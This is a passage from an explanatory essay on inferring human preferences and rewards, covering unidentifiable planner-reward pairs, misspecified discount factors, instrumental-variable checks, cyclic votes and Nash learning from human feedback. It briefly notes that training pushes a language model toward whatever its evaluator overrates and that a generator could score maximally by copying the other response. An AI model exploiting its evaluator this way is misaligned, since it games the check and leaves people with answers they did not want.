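In Jester and Sushi, the comparisons came from each person's own joke ratings or sushi ranking, so no individual could have circular preferences. The agreement cost in those datasets must come from something else, most likely from combining people with different tastes. A low agreement cost can therefore mean either that people's tastes fit one scale or that the embedding is too coarse to capture their disagreements. The embedding loss helps distinguish these cases, but calculating it requires the real preferences for each pair.

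Training doesn't automatically find the best level of detail. In one simulation, Dong and colleagues alternated between fitting the reward and shifting the pool of responses towards those with high rewards. The total excess loss rose over the ten rounds.

### Models flexible enough to explain anything

An analyst who worries that people are irrational might try to learn their biases and their rewards together. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Their behavioural model, called a planner, takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation.

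For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof is short, because the analyst can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. Suppose Ana eats a biscuit with every coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument gives at least three explanations that fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eats the biscuit whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
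| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for eating it, 0 for leaving it |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for eating it, 0 for leaving it |

A friend might say that Ana wants to eat less sugar but gives in to habit. That explanation also fits, but nothing in her behaviour favours it over the others.

Watching Ana in more situations wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, yet the ambiguity remains. In the earlier example, Omar's bedtimes before and after the baby could identify his reward only because the analyst had already fixed the planner.

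The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any correct pair of planner and reward generates the person's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
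2. Each explanation in the table needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the shortest possible.
3. A sensible explanation needs more. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
4. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives another perfect fit of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

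The third step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But the fourth step doesn't need the conjecture, and it holds in any language where changing a sign is easy. An analyst therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether Ana wants more sugar or less.

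The possible loss is large. Suppose a robot acts for someone whose reward could be anything. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

People often agree when they guess what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. Asking Ana what she wants helps only if the analyst assumes that her answer reflects her real wishes, and even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

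A measure of fit, such as the situational confidence of the robots described earlier, can't distinguish between explanations that all fit perfectly. Kitagawa's converse shows the same problem for instruments, since data that pass the test are always compatible with an invalid instrument. Analysts avoid the extreme result by allowing only a few planners, such as noisy or short-sighted ones. This makes contradictions possible again, but each planner they add removes some of them.

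### Slightly wrong behavioural models

Even with a fixed planner, a small mistake in the planner can produce a large mistake in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the gap between the inferred reward and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. The two rewards rank all policies in the same order at 0, are nearly unrelated at about 0.5, and rank policies in opposite orders at 1. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever actions affect what happens next and the analyst's discount factor differs at all from the person's, no method based on a standard behavioural model can guarantee a gap below 0.5.

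They explain this with a small environment, adapted here. Nina can walk straight to work or stop at a café on the way. Reaching the café is worth 1 to her and everything else is worth 0, so at a noise level of 1 she stops there 73% of the time. Her discount factor is 0.95, but the analyst assumes 0.90.

A reward of 1 for reaching the café fits Nina's behaviour. So does a reward of 37 for reaching the café and −40 for then reaching work:

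- At the analyst's discount factor, the café route is worth 37 − 0.90 × 40 = 1.
- At Nina's discount factor, it is worth 37 − 0.95 × 40 = −1.

A robot that used the second reward with the correct discount factor would skip the café. The analyst could not have detected the error from Nina's behaviour, because both rewards predict exactly what she does.

The reversal needs large rewards that nearly cancel. With an error of 0.05 in the discount factor, the reward for reaching work must be below −20, and with an error of 0.001 it must be below −1,000. The theorem allows this because it sets no limit on rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. A cap would prevent the reversal when Nina clearly prefers the café, but not when her options are nearly tied. If the café were worth only 0.01 to her,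 any reward below −0.2 for reaching work could reverse her preference.

They prove a similar result for a wrong belief about what actions do. Suppose someone crosses an icy square. When they try to go right, they move right, up and right, or down and right, each a third of the time. The other directions work similarly. One possible reward function gives 1 for moving straight right and 1 for either right-hand diagonal. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either of those diagonals. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both. With suitable rewards for the other moves, the two functions predict identical behaviour on the ice. When the ice melts and people move where they intend, going right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

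Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. People choose an option about 50.2% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the alternative and about 49.8% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate show that requiring rewards to have some minimum overall size doesn't solve this.

A wrong noise level does much less damage because, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it only rescales the reward. With limited data, the error can still affect the quality of the estimate. In grid simulations, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found it better to slightly underestimate a person's rationality than to overestimate it.

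### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a worst case. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, they can construct, for any dataset, a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward is very different from the inferred one. However, that person must be peculiarly attracted to exactly the actions in the dataset, which seems unlikely.

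They then prove a bound that rules out such cases:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and predicted behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If it halves, the bound halves, so improving the behavioural model tightens the guarantee.

The bound rests on two main assumptions: that a single reward fits the person's behaviour best, and that the model is strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least a fixed amount, c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where strong log-concavity fails.

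Nina's case violates the first assumption, because many combinations of rewards fit her behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate object that the same is true of most real problems. They also criticise the measure of error, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close as numbers but imply opposite preferences. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most:

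2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the discount factor) / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, this comes to 40 nats. By comparison, the figure for giving a 1% probability to something that happens 99% of the time is only 4.5 nats.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In three grid worlds, simulated people either planned too little for the future or overestimated their control over where they moved. The error in the inferred reward stayed small when the behavioural model was nearly right. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model more like the real players, its estimate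 of the pad's location steadily improved.

Each of these tasks had only one unknown number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the pad. A reward with one unknown can't contain large values that cancel each other, as Nina's could. The experiments therefore support Hong and colleagues' bound for simple rewards, but they don't resolve Skalse and Abate's worry about flexible ones.

### Negative controls

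An analyst needs information from outside the fit to catch a wrong model that fits its data. The negative control tests mentioned earlier can provide it by looking for associations that should not exist. Danieli and colleagues describe a study of whether watching Fox News made Americans more likely to vote Republican. Its instrument was the channel's position in the local cable line-up, because channels with lower numbers attract more viewers. The instrument would be invalid if cable companies had given Fox News better positions in conservative areas. The researchers therefore checked whether channel position was associated with the Republican vote in 1996, which would have suggested that politics influenced the position.

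Danieli and colleagues surveyed highly cited economics papers that used instruments and found that 51% ran an indirect check. Many of these checks could make a valid instrument look invalid. One study used American wheat production as an instrument for food aid, to test whether aid affects conflict in the countries that receive it. Orange production depends on similar weather but doesn't supply food aid, so it can serve as a negative control. However, good weather also increases wheat production, so orange production would be associated with conflict even if the instrument were valid. To avoid this problem, the researcher has to hold the instrument, wheat production, constant. Only 24% of the papers with this type of check reported holding their instrument constant.

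A developer can use the same idea to measure a bias towards short answers. Suppose an editor shortens answer A to the length of B without losing any content, and 82% of raters prefer the short version. The log odds are 1.5, which is the bonus B received in the earlier example. Subtracting this from B's lead of 0.5 over A gives −1, so 73% of raters would prefer A on reflection.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) applies a similar check to reward models. It uses school mathematics questions because a correct answer can be short or long. A reward model built on the language model DeBERTa favoured long answers, while some of the best recent reward models had overcorrected and penalised them.

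These checks assume that length shouldn't matter when the content is the same. A busy reader might disagree, since a shorter answer saves time. The assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so the developer has to justify it with something other than the votes.

### Predictions and implausible values

Testing a model on new data helps only if the new situations differ in a relevant way. If the analyst holds back a random tenth of Nina's mornings, both rewards will predict them equally well. But suppose roadworks add another stage to the walk from the café to work. The reward of −40 now comes one step later, so at the analyst's discount factor the café route is worth 37 − 0.81 × 40 = 4.6. The reward of −40 therefore predicts that Nina will stop at the café 99% of the time, while the reward of 1 still predicts 73%. A few dozen mornings would be enough to choose between them.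 The analyst must commit to a planner before seeing the result, because any outcome could be explained by switching to some other planner.

*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test of this kind from real votes on chatbot answers. It selects comparisons in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer, so a reward model that relies on style will do badly. The test can show that a reward model favours style more than people do, but it can't detect a bias in people's votes, because those votes are the standard of correctness.

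The analyst can also look for implausible values, though these aren't always a sign of error. Nobody who knows Nina would believe that she values reaching a café at 37 and walking from there to work at −40. But with the correct discount factor, rewards of 39 and −40 would also make the café route worth 1, and they would correctly predict her behaviour on her usual walk. Reviewing the choices a reward implies in several situations is therefore better than judging the numbers alone. Even then, a reviewer might easily miss the bias in the medical answers, because a modest preference for short answers looks reasonable.

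## Responding to a contradiction

An analyst who finds a contradiction may have to act before finding the assumption that failed. A developer with circular votes still has to train the next model, and a hospital still has to decide which patient to see first. Each possible response makes its own assumption about what went wrong:

| Response | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relax the assumptions slightly | The model is nearly right | A range instead of one answer |
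| Use a model that allows cycles | The cycle reflects real preferences | More votes, and answers chosen at random |
| Divide raters into types | Each type has a consistent ranking | Information about who each rater is |
| Remove circular data | Cycles are mistakes | Possible loss of real disagreement |
| Force consistency | The violation is noise or too small to matter | Loss of the warning |
| Collect better data | The decision can wait | Time and money |
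| Act cautiously | A partial answer is good enough | Fewer decisions |

The analyst could also ignore the contradiction and report the usual estimate. Masten and Poirier (2020), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, discuss a common excuse for this, that a large enough sample will reject almost any model. They reply that some weaker set of assumptions is always consistent with the data. They also cite a 1989 study by Heckman and Hotz, in which observational estimates from models that failed specification tests were much further from the experimental results than estimates from models that passed.

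### Relaxing the assumptions as little as possible

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much an hour of weekly tutoring raises a test score, and assumes that the effect is the same for every pupil. There are two instruments, and the figures for each hold the other constant:

| Instrument | Extra hours of tutoring | Extra points on the test | Implied effect of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving a voucher | 1 | 1 | 1 |
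| Living near a tutoring centre | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If both instruments were valid, the two implied effects would be equal. Masten and Poirier relax the assumption of validity by letting each instrument change the score directly, up to some limit. If the true effect of an hour is 2, the voucher must directly lower scores by one point and living near a centre must directly raise them by three. For any true effect between 1 and 5, the sizes of the two direct effects add up to four points.

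The smallest limits that fit the data are therefore the pairs that add up to four. Masten and Poirier call these pairs the falsification frontier. Each pair leaves exactly one possible effect of tutoring, and together these effects range from 1 to 5. This range is the falsification adaptive set. If the instruments had agreed, it would have been just the usual single estimate. The standard estimate that combines all the instruments can lie far outside the range.

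The frontier doesn't show which instrument is invalid. The true effect may also lie outside the range, because the two instruments' direct effects could be larger than the minimum needed to remove the contradiction. If the voucher directly added two points and living near a centre added six, the effect of tutoring would be −1 and the table would look the same. Masten and Poirier therefore call the range optimistic and recommend trying larger limits too. In this example, the researcher can still conclude that tutoring helps unless they allow both a direct effect of at least one point for the voucher and one of at least five for living near a centre.

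Dropping an assumption entirely is riskier. One researcher might stop trusting the voucher and report an effect of 5, while another stops trusting the tutoring centre and reports 1. Neither would see another contradiction. In *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models*, Kédagni, Li and Mourifié (2020) recommend considering every minimal set of assumptions whose removal resolves the contradiction, and relying only on conclusions that hold whichever set is dropped.

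Sometimes there is only one minimal set. In the earlier lottery example that violated Pearl's inequality, the researcher has to allow that winning can raise doctor visits among uninsured people, but can keep the other assumptions.

Kédagni and colleagues also show that checking only some of a false model's implications can produce a misleadingly precise answer. Suppose 30% of raters skip a question. Among weekday raters, 60% choose A and 10% choose B, so between 60% and 90% prefer A. Among weekend raters, 10% choose A and 60% choose B, so between 10% and 40% prefer A. These ranges don't overlap, which contradicts an analyst's assumption that the two groups have the same preferences.

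But the analyst might look only at two weighted averages of the groups. With 80% of the weight on weekday raters, the range is 50–80%. With 20%, it is 20–50%. The only value in both ranges is 50%, which looks like a perfect estimate. Different choices of weights could have given any other value between 40% and 60%.

### A reward with a margin of error

The same approach works for a reward model if the analyst lets each log odds miss its target by a set margin. For three responses, the smallest margins that work add up to the size of the cycle sum. The next table gives the resulting ranges for two earlier examples.

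| Difference in reward | 60% prefer A to B, B to C and A to C | 55% prefer A to B, B to C and C to A |
|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 0 to 0.41 | −0.40 to 0.20 |
| B minus C | 0 to 0.41 | −0.40 to 0.20 |
| A minus C | 0.41 to 0.81 | −0.20 to 0.40 |

In the first example, A always scores higher than C, and B never scores above A or below C. A developer could safely train on that order. In the second example, every range includes zero, so the votes don't support any order.

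With more responses, the analyst can use a linear-programming solver to find the smallest margin that works for every pair. This margin equals the largest sum per comparison around any loop.

### Training on preferences that form a cycle

A general preference model, which compares two responses directly, can represent a cycle, but it gives no score for a language model to maximise. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead to find a policy (the probabilities with which the language model writes each response) that does at least as well as any alternative in a head-to-head comparison. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each write a response and people choose the winner. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that an equilibrium exists if the players may choose at random.

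Take the earlier cycle in which 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A:

| Policy | Strongest opponent | Share who prefer the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 40% |
| Always B | A | 20% |
| Always C | B | 40% |
| A 20%, B 20%, C 60% | all equally strong | 50% |

The last row is the Nash solution. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the majority's lead over 50% in the comparison between the other two. C gets the most because A's lead over B is 30 points, while the other two leads are 10 points each. If all three majorities were equal, each response would get a third.

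If people compared all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit would give A the highest reward, since A has the most wins overall. A language model that maximised this reward would always write A, even though 60% of people prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues also point out that when a cycle is nearly even, a tiny change in the mix of raters can change which response gets the highest reward, while the Nash probabilities change only slightly.

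If one response beats all the others, the Nash solution always produces it. In Xing's example of a reversed ranking, that response would be A, which the fitted reward wrongly ranked below B.

In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the penalised game has a unique equilibrium. That equilibrium may differ from the probabilities in the table. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses the duality gap, which is zero only at the equilibrium, to measure how far training still has to go. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

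Winning comparisons is also a different goal from giving people as much value as possible. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. One policy writes a response with reward 0 two thirds of the time and a response with reward 2.20 the rest of the time. Another always writes a response with reward 0.69. The first policy has the higher average reward, 0.73, but the second wins 50.5% of comparisons between them.

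The Nash solution makes the most sense when the cycle reflects what people want. If the cycle came from showing A on the left too often, the solution would mix good and bad answers for no reason. Even with a real cycle, two patients who ask the same question may get different advice, and one in five would get B, which most people think is worse than A.

### Mixtures of rater types

A developer can instead assume that there are several types of rater, each with a consistent reward, and estimate each type's reward and share of the raters. As shown earlier, three equally common types explain the circle of two-thirds majorities, but no mixture of types explains the circle of 70% majorities.

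Munos and colleagues argue that a random mix of responses respects diverse preferences better than always writing the same one. But with the three equally common types, each person would get their favourite response only a third of the time. A developer who knew each user's type could give everyone their favourite. In the knee example, the chatbot could ask whether the user wants information, support or practical advice.

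The types are hard to find because very different populations can produce the same pairwise votes. The developer needs several judgments from each rater, or a recorded variable that separates the types. If the chatbot can't identify a user's type, it still has to choose one response for everybody, and the developer can't learn from votes alone how much each type would gain or lose.

### The price of flexibility

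A model that allows cycles needs more data than one that doesn't. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with a case where a scalar reward is correct. There are K responses, and each of the M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs gets n votes. The share of voters who prefer one response to another is 50% plus the first response's reward minus the second's.

The unrestricted method estimates each pair from its own votes. The reward method estimates a score for each response from all of its comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most:

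- Unrestricted: √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)
- Reward: √(2(K − 1) × ln(2K/δ) / nK²)

The first limit is larger than the second by a factor of order √K. With 100 votes per pair and δ = 5%, the first limit is 19 percentage points and the second is 10 for ten responses. For 100 responses, they are 25 and 4 points. The largest error matters because training tends to push a language model toward whatever its evaluator overrates.

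These are upper limits on the errors, and the actual errors may be closer together than the limits are. A neural network that compares pairs can also learn from similar responses, unlike the unrestricted method in the example. The advantage depends on the reward model being right. In the circle of two-thirds majorities, a Bradley-Terry fit would stay off by 17 percentage points on every pair, however many votes the developer collected.

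The better choice therefore depends on the size of the misfit. In the Chatbot Arena data, the misfit was equivalent to an error of about two percentage points. Separate estimates would need about 600 votes per pair to bring their standard error that low, so a scalar reward is probably better with less data.

A compromise is to allow cycles but require strong evidence for them. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) models each pair's log odds as the sum of a difference in scores, a cyclic part and the effects of measured attributes. A Bayesian prior pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the data strongly support it.

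In a simulation of ten items with 20 comparisons per pair, the model's 95% intervals contained the true log odds 92% of the time, compared with 36% for models without a cyclic part. The test favoured the model because the simulated data came from it and always included cycles.

Okahara and colleagues also analysed 10,693 fights from 1936 and 1937 among ten canaries. Males usually beat females, but females tended to beat their own mates. The birds' sex and whether they were mates explained 82% of the part of the results that fits a hierarchy, but only 34% of the cyclic part.

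For votes on AI answers, answer length could explain only the hierarchy, because differences in length add up to zero around any loop. To explain a cycle, the developer needs an attribute of the pair, such as how often one answer appeared before the other.

The model becomes expensive with many items. Its cyclic part has 36 dimensions for ten items and 4,851 for 100.

### Removing circular comparisons

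Developers can also keep a simple model and remove the data that contradict it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, did this with labels from an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-Max, which compared 14 language models' answers to each question in both orders. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw an arrow for each win, and arrows both ways if the verdict changes with the order.
2. Find groups of answers in which a chain of arrows leads from any answer to any other. Every cycle lies inside one of these groups.
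3. Rank the answers within each group by their number of wins.
4. Keep only the labels that agree with the new ranking.

Cleaning kept about 80% of the labels. Yu and colleagues then trained copies of a smaller judge on the original or the cleaned labels and tested them on answers from seven other models. On average, cleaning reduced the share of answers in inconsistent groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random fifth of the labels had almost no effect on this share.

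The judges' agreement with people rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. The human data had about 2,500 labels, so a gain of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. The cleaning clearly made the judges more consistent, but there is little evidence that it made them more accurate.

Yu and colleagues justify the cleaning partly by noting that human annotators agree with each other only 65.7% of the time on such tasks, which they attribute to ambiguity. It could equally mean that people want different things. When the three groups of people with consistent rankings produce the circle of two-thirds majorities, each answer has one win, so the method would treat all three as tied and discard every vote. If a developer instead broke the circle by deleting the comparisons of C with A, the remaining votes would support A over B over C, a ranking that only a third of the people hold.

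Removing labels is easier to defend when they all come from one AI judge, as they did here, because it doesn't exclude any group of people's views. With human votes, the developer should first ask some of the questions again, as in the knee example, to check whether the cycle is noise or real disagreement. The developer should also keep the original votes, because the cleaned data no longer shows the problem.

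### Forcing consistency

An analyst can also leave the data alone and force the result into the permitted range. In the earlier decoy example, the ranking C, A, B had a probability of −0.10. The analyst could set it to zero and divide the other five probabilities by 1.10 so that they add up to one.

The new probabilities describe a possible population, but it behaves differently from the real one. In the data, 40% choose A over B, and 50% choose A when the decoy is also available. In the corrected population, 45% choose A in both cases. The model no longer includes the decoy effect that caused the contradiction, though people still show it. A company that relied on the corrected figures would wrongly expect a decoy to make no difference.

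Setting a negative variance to zero in a Heywood case has a similar effect, because it implies that a score measures the hidden trait without error.

A developer can also train a pairwise model with a penalty for non-zero cycle sums. If the penalty is heavy enough, the model will predict a 50% split for every pair in the circle of two-thirds majorities. It will then pass every test for cycles but predict no better than the scalar reward.

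Forcing consistency is still reasonable when chance can explain the violation. If an estimated share is −1% with a standard error of 3.5 points, zero is a sensible value to report. But replacing negative estimates with zero biases an average over many prompts upward. If the true share is zero for every prompt, the average becomes about 1.4%. An analyst who wants the average should therefore calculate it before correcting any estimates.

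A correction can also be reasonable when it is small and a decision requires consistent numbers. In the earlier stock forecast, changing each probability by 0.011 was enough. A ten-point correction to the decoy data is much harder to justify. In either case, the analyst should report the original figures and the size of the correction so that readers can judge whether it matters.

### Better data and cautious decisions

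New votes can help with most of these choices, but developers can't check every comparison. Formenti and colleagues look for the comparisons most likely to be wrong. They trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and measured how much their predictions varied. In the 10% of comparisons where the models disagreed most, their average prediction favoured the wrong response 40.6% of the time, compared with 24.3% overall. An AI judge decided which response was right, so these figures measure disagreement with that judge rather than with people.

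Choosing comparisons where the average prediction was closest to 50% worked even better, with an error rate of 47.5% in the top tenth. But that measure is a poor target for a language model that writes new comparisons, because the model could get the maximum score by copying the other response.

Formenti and colleagues therefore used disagreement to train two language models against each other. The first writes a response that should cause little disagreement, and the second writes an alternative that should cause as much as possible. On new prompts, the share of comparisons that had high disagreement and were wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. They haven't yet tested whether labelling these comparisons and retraining makes the preference models more reliable.

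Disagreement between models also can't reveal a mistake they all share, such as a bias towards short answers that they learned from the raters. To investigate a cycle, a developer should collect more votes on the pairs that form it, even if the models agree about those pairs.

When better data aren't available in time, the analyst can act only on the conclusions that the existing data support, much as a robot can learn less from a push it can't explain. Okahara and colleagues do this by sorting items into ordered blocks. They rank one block above another only if they have strong evidence for every comparison between the two, and they leave the order within each block open.

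Using 503 interactions among nine guanacos, a relative of the llama, the method placed the only male below all the females with high confidence but found little evidence for ranking many of the females. Under a strict limit on errors, the method put all ten canaries in one block. The data still supported many individual comparisons, including a cycle of three birds, so Okahara and colleagues report those separately.

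A hospital with an inconsistent AI judge could use the same approach, following the judge's order between blocks and asking a nurse to decide the order within each block. This would take more of the nurse's time, but the hospital would no longer use the judge's least reliable comparisons to decide who waits.
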